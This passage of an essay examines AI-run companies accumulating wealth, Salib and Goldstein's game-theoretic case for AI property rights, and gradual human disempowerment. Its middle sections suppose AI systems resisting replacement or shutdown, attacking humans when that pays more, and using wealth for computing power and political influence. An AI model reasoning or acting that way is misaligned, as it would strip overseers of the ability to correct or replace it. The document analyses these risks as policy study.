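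The risk of losing everything matters more over 50 years than over one. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that a thief, a bad investment or a court judgment wipes out the fund. Its chance of lasting 50 years is then 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent.

Courts and legislatures can also intervene, as they have before. When the London merchant Peter Thellusson died in 1797, his will locked up most of his fortune to grow until all his sons and grandsons then living had died. Parliament was alarmed by estimates of how large the fortune would become, and restricted such arrangements in 1800. It did not overturn Thellusson's own will, but decades of lawsuits and poor management consumed so much of the money that his descendants eventually received little more than he had left.

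A company run by software would have a problem that Thellusson's trustees did not, because the AI model that starts the fund will be obsolete long before year 50. Newer systems will probably outcompete the model if the company keeps it, but if the company replaces it, whoever chooses the successor decides what the money is for. The operating agreement could leave that choice to the old model, but the new model's developer would also have a large influence on how it behaves.

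Compounding returns are a slow way to gain power. Suppose an AI-run fund starts out one ten-thousandth as large as everybody else's wealth and grows at 10 percent a year while the rest grows at 3 percent. It would need about 105 years to become a tenth as large. Fears about AI wealth are more plausible if AI systems become much better at business than people, or if there are very many such companies.

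### The case for letting AI systems keep what they earn

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use a model of conflict to argue that AI systems should have the rights to make contracts, own property and sue. They consider systems at least as capable as people, and assume that these systems have goals that conflict somewhat with human goals, can reason strategically, and have at least moderate power to get things done in the world.

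Under current law, such an AI would be the property of the company that made it. If its goals overlapped with the company's by 40 percent, the company would want to replace it with one whose goals overlapped by 80 percent. The AI could foresee this and would have reason to resist, which would give humans a stronger reason to shut it down quickly. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer peace to mutual attack.

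Invented numbers show how this works. In each cell of the table, the humans' pay-off comes first and the AI's second.

| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans leave AI alone | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| Humans attack | 60, 0 | 20, 20 |

If the AI is peaceful, humans get 60 by attacking and 50 by holding back. If the AI attacks, humans get 20 by attacking and nothing by holding back. Humans therefore do better by attacking in either case. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 20 each, when they could have had 50 each by holding back.

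Threatening to punish the AI changes little, because an AI that already expects humans to shut it down has little left to lose. Salib and Goldstein regard rights such as a right not to be shut down as roughly zero-sum, so whatever the AI gains, humans lose. Suppose this right shifted 15 points from humans to the AI whenever both were peaceful. The AI would then get 65 from peace and would no longer want to attack, but humans would get only 35 and would want to attack even more. Humans also could not credibly promise to keep honouring the right as AI systems improved.

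Humans and AIs can both benefit from trade. Humans might offer computing power, for example, in exchange for a cure for a cancer. The two sides could not rely on a treaty not to destroy each other, since nobody would be left to enforce it after a breach, but courts can enforce millions of small bargains. If years of trade raised each side's pay-off from peace from 50 points to 90, both would gain more from peace than from a successful attack, which would yield only 60.

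With these numbers, each side now does best by keeping the peace if it expects the other to do the same, but it should still attack if it expects an attack. Peace therefore depends on each side trusting the other to hold back, and property rights alone do not create that trust. A government that gave AI systems the right to own property while secretly preparing to switch them all off would not have changed the game much.

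Salib and Goldstein point out that the law already gives these rights to corporations, which also pursue goals of their own. If Bayern is right about LLCs, an AI could get the practical benefit of all three rights without any new law. But Salib and Goldstein's argument works only if the AI gains from the trade. In Arrangement A the profits belong to Ana, so an AI with its own aims has no particular stake in them. In Arrangement C the AI could spend the profits on its own aims, which would meet that condition but also alarms the argument's critics. The A-corp proposal falls between the two, because human owners could take the profits but might let the AI keep some.

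### If the economy no longer needs people

The first argument against letting AI systems build up wealth through companies is that they could spend it on computing power to run more copies of themselves, which human managers cannot do. At GPT-6 Sol's price for running Vending-Bench, $1 million would pay for about 9,600 simulated years of management.

Wealth also brings political influence, and a rich enough company could help write the rules that limit how rich such companies may become. Hoel's warning about AI systems inheriting corporate rights is most worrying here, and Brensing's Cypriot pilot would openly spend some of its profits on advocacy.

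In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how humans could lose control without any AI attacking them or planning to. Economies and governments have served people reasonably well partly because firms needed workers and customers, and states needed taxpayers and soldiers. This gave ordinary people leverage beyond their votes, since they could strike, refuse to buy or refuse to fight. If AI systems can do the work more cheaply, firms that keep humans in charge will lose business to firms that don't. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI-run companies would have less reason to care what its citizens want, much as some governments with large oil revenues do now.

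Each step could look sensible by itself, such as a café chain letting software choose its suppliers or a bank letting software approve loans. Kulveit and colleagues also expect losses in one area to worsen losses in others, because those who gain economic power can use it to shape politics and culture, and then remove whatever rules still protect people.

Human ownership of the companies could soften this a great deal, because the owners would receive the profits even when nobody needed their labour. A pension fund full of shares in AI-run companies might make its savers rich, but they would depend entirely on their legal claim to the profits and would have lost the bargaining power that came from doing the work. In Arrangements B and C, humans don't have even that claim. A single company without members would hardly matter, but if such companies owned a large share of the economy, they would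 pay humans only for what the companies still needed from them.

The trials so far don't fit either side's account very well. The agents were too weak to threaten anyone, and Andon Market still needs Carson. His remark that it is "almost like I'm running the store" suggests that the AI depends on human labour for nearly everything that happens in the shop. The two sides disagree about what would happen if agents became more capable and needed people less.

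### Would much stronger AI systems still trade?

Salib and Goldstein expect humans to have something to sell for longer than many people think. Their main reason is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything.

Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or inspect 10 houses in an hour, while Ben can write one report or inspect one house. The AI gives up ten reports for each house it inspects, while Ben gives up only one. Both gain if Ben does an inspection and the AI gives him, say, five reports in return. If the AI improves and can write 1,000 reports an hour but still inspect only 10 houses, it gives up 100 reports per inspection, so it can offer Ben more and still gain. On this view, progress in AI could make human work more valuable.

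The example assumes that the AI's hours are scarce. If anyone can start another copy for $1 an hour, and it inspects ten houses in that hour, each inspection costs 10 cents and nobody will pay Ben more than that. He could still find work, but he couldn't live on it. How long trade supports people therefore depends heavily on whether computing power stays expensive. Even if it does, Ben might not be able to support himself, because the companies buying computing power would also bid up the price of the land and electricity he needs.

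The AI must also prefer to buy what humans own rather than take it. In the invented game, the AI's payoff was 60 from a successful attack and 90 from peace with trade. A much stronger AI might get 100 from an attack, and then no court could make trade the better choice. Salib and Goldstein's argument seems strongest for AI systems powerful enough to cause great harm but not powerful enough to win easily.

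### Can humans take the rights back?

If AI-run companies became too rich, a legislature could restrict them by withdrawing property rights. This power is an important safeguard against gradual disempowerment, but it is a weakness for Salib and Goldstein's purposes because an AI that expects to lose its property has less reason to remain peaceful.

Let *q* be the probability, in the AI's view, that its rights will last long enough for it to enjoy the 40 points from trade. It prefers peace when

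50 + 40*q* > 60,

which means it must think the chance is better than 25 percent. If it grows stronger and could get 80 from an attack, the chance must be better than 75 percent. The AI would need the firmest promise just when humans had most reason to want a way out.

Withdrawal may also be difficult. Delaware's legislature can repeal its LLC statute, but the US Constitution requires governments to pay for private property they take for public use, and that protection covers companies. A legislature could therefore end a company's legal existence more easily than it could confiscate its fund. The company might also have moved abroad or made large donations to legislators by the time the legislature wanted to act.

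Wealth limits that a legislature announces in advance would probably do less harm to trust than a general power to confiscate. A law could let AI-run companies without human owners hold up to $10 million each and require them to pay anything above that to the public. An AI could plan for a rule like this and would still gain from trading. The law would have to count companies under common control as one, because otherwise an AI with $1 billion could keep it all by splitting it among 100 companies.
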